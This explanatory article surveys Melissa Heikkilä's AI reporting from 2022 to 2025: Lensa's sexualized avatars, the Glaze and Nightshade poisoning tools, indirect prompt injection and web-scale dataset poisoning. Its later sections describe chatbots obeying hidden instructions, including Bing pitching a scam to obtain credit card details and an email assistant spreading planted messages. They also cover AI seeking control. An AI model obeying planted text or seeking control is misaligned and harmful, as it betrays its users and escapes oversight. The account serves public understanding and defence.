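# Melissa Heikkilä at The Algorithm, 2022 to 2025: reporting on generative AI, the EU AI Act and AI harms

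## Melissa Heikkilä and The Algorithm, 2022 to 2025

Melissa Heikkilä is a Finnish journalist who covers artificial intelligence for the Financial Times. From May 2022 to January 2025 she worked at the magazine MIT Technology Review, where she wrote The Algorithm, its weekly email newsletter on AI. During that time, the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, the chatbot ChatGPT came out that November, and the European Union held the final negotiations over its AI Act. She often reported on the use of people's pictures and artwork without their consent, how easily outsiders can hijack chatbots, and the EU's attempt to regulate AI according to the risk of each use.

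Heikkilä earned a degree in communication and media studies at the University of Helsinki and worked for the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat and the broadcaster Yle, where she was also a news anchor. At The Economist, she wrote for the Europe, finance and international sections and became assistant news editor. She then joined Politico Europe as a technology reporter, covering digital tax, the gig economy and consumer policy before moving to AI and taking charge of a weekly newsletter, AI: Decoded, as the business journalism site Talking Biz News reported at the time. Forbes put her on its "30 under 30" list for European media in 2020, according to her MIT Technology Review staff biography.

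Heikkilä's job at Politico coincided with the beginnings of the AI Act, a draft of which leaked in 2021. She recalled in *Why the Stories We Tell About AI Matter with Melissa Heikkilä*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, that she had watched the law take shape from the lobbying and speculation through the first draft to the negotiations. Few reporters who turned to AI after ChatGPT had that background. She moved to MIT Technology Review in May 2022. The Financial Times then hired her as its AI correspondent, starting on 27 January 2025, according to Talking Biz News.

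### The newsletter

Karen Hao wrote The Algorithm before Heikkilä. MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao* page describes her as a senior AI reporter with a particular interest in the technology's ethics and social impact, so the newsletter already leaned toward those subjects. The Webby Awards' *The Algorithm* (2019) lists Hao's version among that year's nominees. In December 2020, MIT Technology Review's *Newsletter Preferences* page still offered it on Fridays, to paying subscribers only, with the motto "Artificial intelligence, demystified".

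In late 2022 MIT Technology Review launched five newsletters: The Algorithm, which came out on Mondays, and four others on China, climate and energy, health, and technology policy. Heikkilä, who had joined the staff some months earlier, therefore began writing The Algorithm that autumn. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards (2023), the magazine reported almost 400,000 subscribers across the five lists and described the tone as "conversational and chatty". Heikkilä's time on the newsletter had ended by January 2025. James O'Donnell had taken over by the time of Online Journalism Awards' *MIT Technology Review newsletter portfolio* (2025), in which the magazine reported that 44% of recipients open a typical issue. According to MIT Technology Review's *James O'Donnell* page, he covers what happens when AI leaves the research lab for uses such as autonomous vehicles and robotic surgery.

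Each issue opened with a first-person, usually opinionated essay of several hundred words. "Deeper Learning" summarized one longer piece, often by a colleague, and "Bits and Bytes" listed a handful of stories from other outlets, with a line or two of comment on each. In the issue of 19 June 2023, the essay was about Meta's AI leaders, "Deeper Learning" summarized a colleague's five takeaways from the European Parliament's vote on the AI Act, and "Bits and Bytes" included the €105 million that the French start-up Mistral had raised four weeks after it was founded. Another item covered Britain's hopes of becoming a world center for AI regulation. "I'm skeptical," Heikkilä wrote, because British companies would have to follow the EU's rules anyway to sell in Europe.

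Readers can easily mistake these essays for magazine stories, since the website carries both. The essay on Lensa, an app that turns selfies into stylized portraits, went to subscribers first. MIT Technology Review (2022) then posted it online on 13 December, with a link to a separate, reported story about the same app. An early issue drew on *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), a magazine story of 16 September about the Polish illustrator Greg Rutkowski, whose name had become a popular prompt. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), also a magazine story, quotes four outside researchers by name, describes their work, gives Microsoft's reply and notes that Google and OpenAI declined to comment. The Lensa essay also quotes researchers, but it rests mainly on Heikkilä's own experience with the app and ends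 with what she hopes will happen. The magazine stories are therefore usually the better source for disputed facts, and the newsletter is the better source for Heikkilä's opinions.

### Generative models, language models and training data

Most of the reporting concerns generative models, which are AI systems that learn patterns from examples and then produce text, images or other media. Stable Diffusion, for example, generates images from a user's written description.

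A language model is a generative model that produces text by predicting what comes next. Given the words "The capital of Finland is", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow, high for "Helsinki" and low for nearly everything else. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this enough times produces a paragraph or a working computer program. In practice, the model often predicts a fragment of a word rather than a whole one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions.

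A model learns from examples called training data, which developers often collect in bulk from the web. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit the examples better. The more often an association recurs in the data, the stronger it is in the finished model. Heikkilä returned to this point in several contexts because it explains two different problems. If pictures of women on the web are disproportionately sexual, an image model's pictures of women will tend to be too. Anyone who can slip enough material into the data can also change how the model behaves.

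### How Heikkilä thought reporters should cover AI

The researchers Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney host The Good Robot, a podcast on feminism and technology. Their conversation with Heikkilä dates from about the middle of April 2023, when ChatGPT was less than five months old. Heikkilä says she published the security story, which came out on 3 April, "a couple of weeks ago", and McInerney jokes about Gwyneth Paltrow's trial over a skiing accident, which had ended on 30 March.

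McInerney asked what advice Heikkilä would give to reporters new to the subject. Heikkilä first praised the newsrooms that had taken it up, because she considered journalism one of the strongest means of holding technology companies to account while "we just don't have regulation right now". (Europe did have its data protection law, the GDPR, which she later mentioned as the one lesson anybody had drawn from social media.) She complained that reporters who lack the time to learn how a system works tend to repeat the company's account of it, and so credit the product with more than it can do.

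Heikkilä was most annoyed by reporters who write about AI as if it were a person. Her example was the claim that a chatbot can "tell me to leave my wife", presumably a reference to a New York Times columnist's exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot that February. She argued that such wording gives the company free publicity, because it makes the product sound clever enough to have opinions, and lets the reporter skip the useful question of why the model produced that text. She wanted words to be simple as well as exact, so she preferred to say that a model makes things up where engineers say that it "hallucinates".

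She did not always follow this rule, which is hard to keep to in a chatty newsletter. In the December 2022 issue, she had called language models "confident bullshitters", which was a good warning but described them as if they were people.

Heikkilä also focused on the people affected by AI. By April 2023 she was "kind of done" with general talk about generative AI and wanted to look at surveillance, the public sector's use of AI and what happened once companies had built the new models into products. One example is her story about the image generator Midjourney. A biologist and a friend who studies the placenta had tried to generate a picture of one and found that Midjourney blocked the word. Heikkilä found that it also blocked many other words for female anatomy, including "cervix" and "fallopian tubes". The company was trying to stop users from making pornography, and banning words was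 a quick fix for a model whose training data tied those words to sexual images. She thought a separate version for scientists and teachers might help, but said she did not know the solution.

In the interview, Heikkilä said that these models are "actually quite, you know, simple stupid systems" which only look impressive. That is defensible as a description of the training task, which is to predict the next word, but it no longer describes what the models can do. By late 2026 the best of them were finishing software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and solving mathematical problems that had defeated specialists. The remark was questionable even in 2023. Heikkilä said in the same conversation that nobody really understands how image models arrive at their results, which is hard to reconcile with calling them simple. She also said that a chatbot is "just generating text",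 though her security story two weeks earlier had explained how text from a chatbot with access to someone's email could end up sending private information to a thief. The advice about exact language still holds, because a reporter can describe precisely what a very capable system does, and the need to do so has grown.

### The argument over extinction

The opinion that AI is less than it seems is relevant to the largest dispute Heikkilä covered in 2023, over whether AI might one day wipe out humanity. At the end of May, leading figures in the field signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was only twenty-two words long because, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

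Three weeks later Heikkilä (2023), in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, reported from a press event at Meta's offices in Paris. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of a superintelligent system taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous". Joelle Pineau, the company's vice president for AI research, made a more careful objection. She said that a rational discussion of risk multiplies the probability of an outcome by its severity, and that people who worry about extinction have in effect made the severity infinite. Infinity times any probability above zero is infinity, so extinction outweighs every other concern however unlikely it is, and nobody has attention left for the harm AI is already doing.

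Pineau's point is sound against anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss, but the case for concern does not need that assumption. A one percent chance of losing all eight billion people alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives, about the death toll of the Second World War, and one can weigh that finite number against others. The signatories themselves compare extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, treating it as one grave risk among several. The strength of the case therefore depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows how to measure.

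Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, think it is high enough to worry about. Heikkilä named both as LeCun's opponents but did not give their reasons. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), a New Yorker profile of Hinton, gives the core of the argument. Whatever goal a system has, more control over its surroundings will usually help it reach that goal. A system that is good enough at planning may therefore seek control as a means to its goal, without malice and without being asked to. Hinton's research question is how to keep AI systems from ever wanting control, and "nobody knows the answer". The thought experiment that LeCun mocked in Paris, about a machine that ruins the world to make paper clips, illustrates the same reasoning with a deliberately silly goal, and the silliness does not weaken the argument.

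LeCun and Pineau also questioned the motives behind the warnings. LeCun said that OpenAI was ahead and that strict laws would "slam the door" on everyone behind it. Heikkilä attributed the charge to them and pointed out that Meta had an interest too, since it had been slower than its rivals to put generative AI into products and was counting on openly released models to catch up. The charge fits Hinton and Bengio less well, because Hinton had left Google that May and Bengio was a university professor. Heikkilä also wrote that influential people at Google and Microsoft had "gone all in" on warnings of extreme risk. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, arguing that the warnings come mainly from the heads of specialized AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's own DeepMind), while most executives of the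 large technology firms downplay the risk.

On balance the issue leans toward the skeptics. It opens with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, comparing the fear of AI to a contagious ghost story, and it quotes nobody who holds the opposite view. Heikkilä did not say outright that the risk was unreal, and the essay is fair to Meta's critics about money. But it does not explain why two of the three most honored researchers in the field disagreed with the third. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, covered the same event for Fortune and also reported LeCun's opinion that large language models were a passing fad, though they are still at the center of the field more than three years later.

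### At the Financial Times

Heikkilä worked with the magazine again after her move. In October 2025 MIT Technology Review (2025) announced The State of AI, a six-part newsletter series produced with the Financial Times and starting on 3 November. For one installment Heikkilä, by then a technology correspondent at the Financial Times, discussed chatbot companions and privacy with Eileen Guo, a features and investigations reporter at MIT Technology Review. Heikkilä had raised the subject on the podcast in 2023, advising that people should probably not tell these programs their "deepest darkest secrets".

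## Images used without consent: Lensa avatars, Glaze and Nightshade

Prisma Labs launched the photo-editing app Lensa in 2018 and added a feature called Magic Avatars in November 2022. Users uploaded selfies, paid a small fee and received between 50 and 200 portraits of themselves in themes such as "Rock Star" or "Astronaut". In *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*, a study of the press coverage, Miltner (2024) reports that after the feature launched, users installed the app more than 13.5 million times and spent more than $29 million in 12 days.

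Heikkilä tried the app and described the results in MIT Technology Review's *The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me* (12 December 2022). Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless, and another 14 showed her in very little clothing and sexualized poses. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and many of the pictures showed a generic Asian woman who looked like an anime or video-game character. A couple of the avatars appeared to be crying. A white female colleague got only a couple of nudes, while a colleague with Chinese heritage got results much like Heikkilä's.

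Heikkilä then told the app that she was a man. Her story says it still produced female nudes and sexualized poses, but also more realistic, clothed avatars, several of which showed her in the white coat of a chef or doctor. These results are compatible if the male setting made nudes rarer without eliminating them, but she gave no count, so the size of the change is unknown. The next day's newsletter mentioned only the clothed pictures, which makes the difference between the settings look greater than it was.

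This consumer test proves that the app undressed a customer who had not asked for it, which is enough for a complaint about consent. It cannot show how often this happened to Asian women in general, because all 100 avatars came from one woman's selfies and are closer to one observation than to 100. Heikkilä did not report whether her colleagues had uploaded similar photos, and gave no exact figures for them.

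Other reporters got similar results with photos of other people. Miltner describes a Guardian test in which the app turned a photo of the aviator Amelia Earhart into a nude leaning on what looked like a bed. In another case, a light-skinned Black writer received avatars that made her look white.

### How the bias got into the avatars

Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had trained on LAION-5B. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper introducing the data set, describes 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts, 2.32 billion of them in English. The German nonprofit LAION collected the pairs from the web. The text is typically the "alt text" that a website attaches to a picture for people who use screen readers. Software discarded pairs in which the text did not seem to match the picture, but this filter did not check for indecent images or for permission to use them. In September 2022 Heikkilä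 had reported that a search of the data for "Asian" brought up almost nothing but pornography.

A model called CLIP links words to pictures. It turns every picture and every caption into a list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until a picture and its caption lie close together and mismatched pairs lie far apart. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP to convert a user's prompt into numbers. These guide a second network, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture is left. A prompt for an Asian woman therefore carries the training data's sexual associations into the picture, even when the user doesn't ask for them.

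Aylin Caliskan, a University of Washington researcher who had studied CLIP, told Heikkilä that it associates women with sexual content and men with careers in fields such as medicine and business. Other research supports this. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey, cites evidence of sexual objectification in nine CLIP models, all trained on large crawls of the web. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP with 374 words in ten categories of bias. They then looked for the source of the biases and found the same stereotypes in a large data set that developers use to train CLIP models.

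Ryan Steed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told Heikkilä that somebody has to choose the training data, build the model and decide whether to do anything about its biases. Prisma Labs, which makes Lensa, replied that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders, and that neither it nor Stability AI could have consciously introduced bias, because the model had learned from unfiltered pictures made by humans.

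That defense explains the source of the bias, but not why Prisma passed it on to customers. Stability AI's spokesperson said the company had released the original model with a safety filter that would have removed such pictures, and that Lensa did not appear to have used it. Prisma also seems to have had some control over the results, because choosing the male setting changed what the app did with the same woman's face. Heikkilä guessed that this setting used different hidden prompts. The word "woman" alone might have been enough to bias the model toward nudity, so Prisma's prompts may not be the only cause, but the company could still have turned on the filter.

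Prisma said it had adjusted the relationship between certain words and images but gave no details. In late November, Stability AI released a new version that left out pictures that recurred often in the training data, to weaken the associations that repetition creates.

Miltner read 135 English-language articles about Lensa and found that coverage peaked on 13 December, the day after Heikkilä's story. Miltner counts that story among a handful that set the agenda for the rest. She criticises the press for blaming the model and the web's data almost exclusively, which made the harm look inevitable and the companies look barely responsible. The criticism only partly fits Heikkilä's story, which gives Prisma's explanation plenty of space but also quotes Steed and says, in Heikkilä's own voice, that the developers had chosen to give men space suits and women "cosmic G-strings".

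### Sexualized images since Lensa

Within a year, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) published a more careful test in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from India", covering 27 countries, and generated 50 images for each. Software estimated how likely each image was to be sexually suggestive. The average estimate was 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. Because the prompts differed only in the country, this is much better evidence than Heikkilä's that the model sexualizes some groups of women more than others, and it concerns a version released after Stability AI's changes. The study is not wholly independent of her story, since Caliskan was her main expert. It singles out Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women, so it is weaker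 support for what she wrote about women of East Asian descent.

Heikkilä also warned that nothing prevented people from using the same technology to make nude images of women from their social media photos. This more serious prediction came true. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of such images on the forum 4chan, notes that earlier face-swapping tools required considerable skill. Models like Stable Diffusion removed that obstacle, and researchers have since audited 20 websites that sell "nudification" as a service. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the businesses involved, including model makers, app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors, nearly all of which remain in place when one app is taken down.

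In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. It gave platforms a year to set up a procedure for removing these images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law mostly helps after somebody has made and posted the image.

### Greg Rutkowski and the limits of opting out

Lensa's customers uploaded their own photos, but nobody had asked the artists whose work was in the training data. Heikkilä had reported on the artists' side three months earlier in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it*, her story about Greg Rutkowski. Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, showed Rutkowski's name in about 93,000 of them, compared with 2,000 or fewer for Picasso or Michelangelo. His name was popular partly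 because an earlier image generator had offered it as an example prompt. Rutkowski had also made his work easy to scrape by posting many high-quality pictures on the portfolio site ArtStation, with English alt text for people with visual impairments. When he searched online for one of his own pieces, he found pictures that carried his name but were not his.

Artists had little recourse. The manager of the painter Steve Henderson told Heikkilä that a request to Stability AI to remove Henderson's work was "neither acknowledged nor answered". Stability AI's chief technology officer told artists to contact LAION instead. The EU AI Act's duties on copyright and training data were still years away. Even if a company honors such a request, it cannot recall an open model it has already released. *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*, by Harrison Dupré for Futurism, reported that somebody built a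 separate Rutkowski generator after Rutkowski asked Stability AI to remove his work.

### How Glaze hides a style

Karla Ortiz, an illustrator whom Heikkilä had interviewed for the Rutkowski story, soon met Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* reports that Zhao offered to help and that Ortiz wished for a tool that would produce bananas whenever someone used her name as a prompt. Ortiz and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies in January 2023. Zhao's group released Glaze that March.

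Glaze targets fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, specific set of examples. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that about 20 pictures by one artist and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card are enough to produce a convincing imitator. A model works with a numerical summary of each picture. Glaze picks a style far from the artist's own and alters the pixels until the summary resembles that style, while keeping the changes too faint to bother a human viewer. A realistic charcoal portrait still looks like one to a person, but its summary resembles that of an abstract painting by Jackson Pollock. A model that trains on enough of these pictures connects the artist's name with the wrong style.

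The Chicago group asked more than 1,000 members of the art community about the threat and the tool. About 93% of artists rated the protection as successful, and 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the work. When an artist had treated only a quarter of their online pictures, 87% still rated the protection as successful. Artists have the best eye for style, but their ratings depend on how hard the imitator tries.

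### How Nightshade turns dogs into cats

Heikkilä got an exclusive preview of the group's next tool, Nightshade, and described it in *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* (MIT Technology Review, 23 October 2023). The tool uses data poisoning, altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly. Unlike Glaze, which protects one artist's style from imitators, Nightshade damages the general model for everyone who uses it.

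Suppose the aim is to make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs. The crude method is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, found that this takes 500 to 1,000 pictures, and that a person or a simple filter can spot the mismatch. Nightshade starts instead with a real photo of a dog, *x*, and its true caption. It also takes a picture of a typical cat, *a*, and then looks for a small change, *δ*, that solves

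minimize the distance between F(*x* + *δ*) and F(*a*), with *δ* smaller than *p*

where F is the model's numerical summary of a picture and *p* is the largest change that people will not notice. The result looks like a dog to a person and has a dog's caption, but its numbers are close to a cat's. A model that trains on enough such pictures learns to answer the word "dog" with a cat.

In Heikkilä's account, 50 poisoned images were enough to give Stable Diffusion's dogs too many limbs and cartoonish faces, and 300 turned them into cats. A later version of the Nightshade paper reports success with about 100 images. The damage also spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so a user could not avoid it by rephrasing the prompt.

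Shan and colleagues explain that such small numbers can affect models that have seen billions of pictures because a poisoner has to outweigh only the pictures of one subject. About 0.1% of the images in LAION-Aesthetic, the part of LAION-5B most often used for training, are labeled with the word "dog". The test conditions also kept the numbers low. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers updated a finished model with 100,000 new images, of which only about 100 would be labeled as dogs at the same rate. In a model that they trained from scratch, the poison had to equal about 2% of the clean data on the subject. LAION-Aesthetic has 600 million images, including about 600,000 labeled as dogs, so a poisoner would need about 12,000 images to reach 2%.

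This rough calculation agrees with what Zhao told Heikkilä, that doing real damage to the larger models would take thousands of poisoned samples. Zhao was answering a question about malicious use and meant to be reassuring, but the same requirement applies to artists, who would have to act together on the same subjects. They might be able to, since people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and an experiment Heikkilä had covered in April showed that $60 was enough to get chosen pictures into large data sets.

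Opt-out lists are voluntary and nobody can check whether a company respects them, so Zhao wanted to deter scraping without permission by making it risky enough that paying for a license would look better. In *Meet Nightshade*, an interview for The Markup, Shawn Shan, the paper's lead author, told Keegan that artists would win even if companies learned to filter out the poisoned pictures, because filtering would keep their work out of the training data. Shan also confirmed that the tool does nothing for pictures that companies have already scraped.

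Heikkilä quoted outside experts who took the work seriously, including Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University, who knew of no robust defense against such attacks. She did not quote anyone who doubted the protection would last. The artist Autumn Beverly, who had taken her work offline after finding it in LAION's data, said the two tools had given her the confidence to post it again.

### Whether the protection lasts

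That confidence worried Hönig, Rando and colleagues, whose 2024 paper *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* cites Heikkilä's Rutkowski story as evidence of what artists fear. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists, five historical and five living. For each artist, they trained one model on protected pictures and another on unprotected ones, then asked people which model's output was better. People would prefer the output of the model trained on protected pictures about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

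The median was above 40% for all three tools with the researchers' most effective method for getting around the protection. The methods relied on image-processing techniques that already existed when the tools came out. Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to defeat it, and the figure was 30% with a standard training program slightly different from the one its developers had used.

The study is small, and its judges were online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to help expose the tools' weaknesses. Artists would probably notice more flaws in the imitations. But most people who might buy an imitation instead of the original are not artists, so laypeople's opinions matter in assessing the threat to artists' income.

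The paper also makes a broader argument that does not depend on these percentages. An artist has to choose a protection before publishing a picture, but an imitator can download the picture and wait for a method that removes the protection, and later updates to the protection tool cannot change the downloaded copy.

The Glaze team thanked the researchers and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2. It said the attack often spoils the picture, especially faces and textured work. The team also released version 2.1 with stronger protection. The two sides mainly disagreed over whether imperfect tools are worth having. The team compared Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them, and said artists know they will have to update.

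The comparison is only half right, because an antivirus update protects the whole computer from then on, whereas a new version of Glaze protects only the pictures that artists post or replace afterwards. The team is more convincing about casual imitators, many of whom will not bother with an extra step, and an artist who has to post work to find customers loses little by using a free tool. Glaze does harm when it leads artists to publish pictures they would otherwise have withheld. The Glaze team says on its website that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and does little for styles that the base models have already learned, so it is probably least useful to somebody as widely copied as Rutkowski.

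Nightshade faced a similar challenge in August 2025, when *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) presented a system that detected 99.98% of Nightshade images in tests without wrongly flagging any clean ones. The filters with reported detection rates in the Nightshade paper had caught fewer than half. LightShed can also remove the alterations, and it works on Glaze and other tools. Shan was willing to call it a win if companies detected altered pictures and left them out, but a company that can clean the pictures has no reason to exclude them. It is unknown whether any company uses this method. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, put downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million and said the researchers wanted to warn artists and encourage better defenses.

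AI companies can also limit imitation themselves. In March 2025 a new image model in ChatGPT set off a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. The studio had few legal options because copyright protects particular works, not styles. But OpenAI then said it would block some requests for the styles of living artists. This rule covers only OpenAI's products, and anybody can still fine-tune an open model on 20 downloaded pictures.

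## Prompt injection and the security of language models

Nightshade works because AI companies train their models on material that strangers control. Six months before previewing it, Heikkilä had warned that chatbots were about to rely on such material in a more dangerous way, by reading web pages and emails while people used them. MIT Technology Review published the story, "Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster", on 3 April 2023, shortly after OpenAI announced that other companies could build ChatGPT into products that browse the web. The story covered jailbreaks, hidden instructions that make a chatbot act against its user, and poisoned training data. Heikkilä wrote that attackers would need no programming skills and that there was "no known fix".

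### Why models confuse data with instructions

Most software keeps its instructions separate from its data. When a customer types a name into a web form, the database should store the text and never run it as a command. In an SQL injection attack (SQL is a common database language), an attacker types a command into the form and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by using queries that mark the input as data.

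Language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. (The NCSC publishes only the initials of its staff's surnames.) The developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email all go into one prompt, and the model predicts the next word from the whole of it. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* compares the result to a drive-through worker who hands over the contents of the cash drawer because a customer asked for them while ordering food.

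Developers label the parts of a prompt and train models to put the user's requests ahead of anything in a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined what happens to these labels inside several models and found that a model identifies the source of a text mainly by how it sounds. A command on a web page that sounds like a user's request therefore affects the model much as a real request would. MIT Technology Review's July 2026 story about the research, *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, reported that swapping the labels made almost no difference. Charles Ye told the magazine that the problem may well be unsolvable.

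The experiments used models from 2025 and show that training had not taught those models to rely on the labels. They do not prove that no training could. Even perfect labels would leave a difficulty, because people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. If a user says "do what the plumber's email asks", the email becomes instructions, and the software has to work out which of the plumber's requests the user would agree to.

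### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user types something meant to override the developer's instructions. A jailbreak does this to get around the model's safety rules. Heikkilä described a "cottage industry" of Reddit users who got ChatGPT to endorse conspiracy theories or suggest shoplifting by asking it to play another AI without restrictions. OpenAI added known jailbreaks to its training data and used other chatbots to look for new ones, but users kept finding more.

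Heikkilä considered indirect prompt injection a far bigger problem, because the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model acts on them when it reads them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the term in February 2023.

Suppose Anna asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's email. The software adds ten messages to the prompt after her request. One is a newsletter from a stranger, who has included an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to mention pancakes. Anna cannot see the instruction, but the model receives it in the same form as everything else, so her summary may end with a remark about pancakes. The stranger did not need her password or a flaw in her computer. The potential harm depends on what else the assistant can do. If it can search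 her mailbox and send messages, the stranger could use a hidden instruction to request private information instead, and Anna might never notice.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had tried almost the same thing with his own online biography. He added a line in white text, asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. GPT-4, the model behind Bing's chatbot, later produced a biography saying that he had won several awards "but unfortunately none for his work with cows".

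Kai Greshake, a security researcher and student at Saarland University, showed Heikkilä a more malicious prompt injection. He hid a prompt on his own website and opened the site in Microsoft's Edge browser, where the Bing chatbot could read the page. Although the user had done nothing but visit the page, the chatbot wrote a sales pitch that appeared to come from a Microsoft employee selling discounted products, and tried to get the user's credit card details.

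The paper by Greshake and colleagues includes a similar scam with a fake Amazon gift card. The researchers had not told the chatbot how to persuade anyone, but it came up with a limited-time offer. They also found that Bing ended a chat when a user typed a jailbreak but not when similar text came from a web page. In another test, an email assistant forwarded a planted message to everyone in the user's address book, as a computer worm would.

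These demonstrations were small. The team planted its Bing prompts in pages on its own computers, and the email assistant was a mock-up that handled prepared messages and could not reach a real mailbox. Planted instructions aimed at a code-writing tool were much less effective inside larger programs. The paper gives examples but no success rates, so it proved that the attack was possible on a real product but did not show how reliably it worked.

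### What $60 would have bought

The story's account of data poisoning contains a mistake. It says that Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and his co-authors spent $60 on web domains and filled them with images of their choosing, which ended up in large data sets, and that they also added sentences to Wikipedia. Their paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), states that they poisoned no data sets and did not edit Wikipedia. The $60 is their estimate of what an attacker would have had to pay.

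The attack is possible because a data set like LAION-400M is a list of web addresses and captions, and its users have to download the pictures themselves. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anybody can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000. They bought a few domains only to count the visitors, who got an error message instead of a picture. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

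To test the effect of poisoned data, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the data and trained a model on it. The change made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Their Wikipedia attack relied on developers training on snapshots taken at predictable times. An edit made just before the snapshot stays in the data even if a volunteer removes it minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could get false material into 6.5% of English articles this way, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale.

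The error makes the experiment sound more dramatic than it was, but the danger was real and partly fixable. Six data sets now come with a digital fingerprint of each image, so downloaders can discard any picture that has changed, though this also discards pictures that a website has only resized. In one older collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched the originals. The team found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack, but Tramèr told Heikkilä it was only a matter of time.

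### The companies' replies and the October 2023 issue

Google and OpenAI declined to comment. Microsoft said it was monitoring how people might misuse its products. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led its AI security work, conceded that "there is no silver bullet at this point". He did not comment on whether his team had found any indirect prompt injection before Bing's chatbot launched. Simon Willison, the independent developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, also knew of no good fix.

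Six months later the companies were connecting chatbots to people's private data. Google had linked its chatbot Bard to Gmail and Google Docs, ChatGPT was about to search the web, and Meta was adding chatbots to WhatsApp and Instagram. In *Why Big Tech's bet on AI assistants is so risky*, an October 2023 issue of The Algorithm, Heikkilä wrote that the companies were making everyone vulnerable to scams and hacks "on a massive scale". She herself now said that the models were already the disaster for security and privacy that Tramèr had predicted in April.

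Google told Heikkilä that prompt injection was not a solved problem, and that it was using spam filters, specially trained models and staged attacks to defend against it. OpenAI did not comment on the record, and Meta did not reply in time. Within about a month, a researcher showed that a shared Google Doc could make Bard leak a user's data. Willison (2023) reported that Google said it had fixed the flaw. He called such attacks inevitable whenever a system combines private data with text from outsiders.

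### Attacks since 2023

Researchers have kept finding these flaws in nearly every kind of assistant. A study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) demonstrates 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Heikkilä had described this danger in October 2023. Soon after OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few hidden words in a document could change what its agent did, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft patched a flaw in its Copilot assistant that exposed personal data after a single click, according to CX Today's *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt*. In early 2026 the security firm PromptArmor got private data out of Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office tasks.

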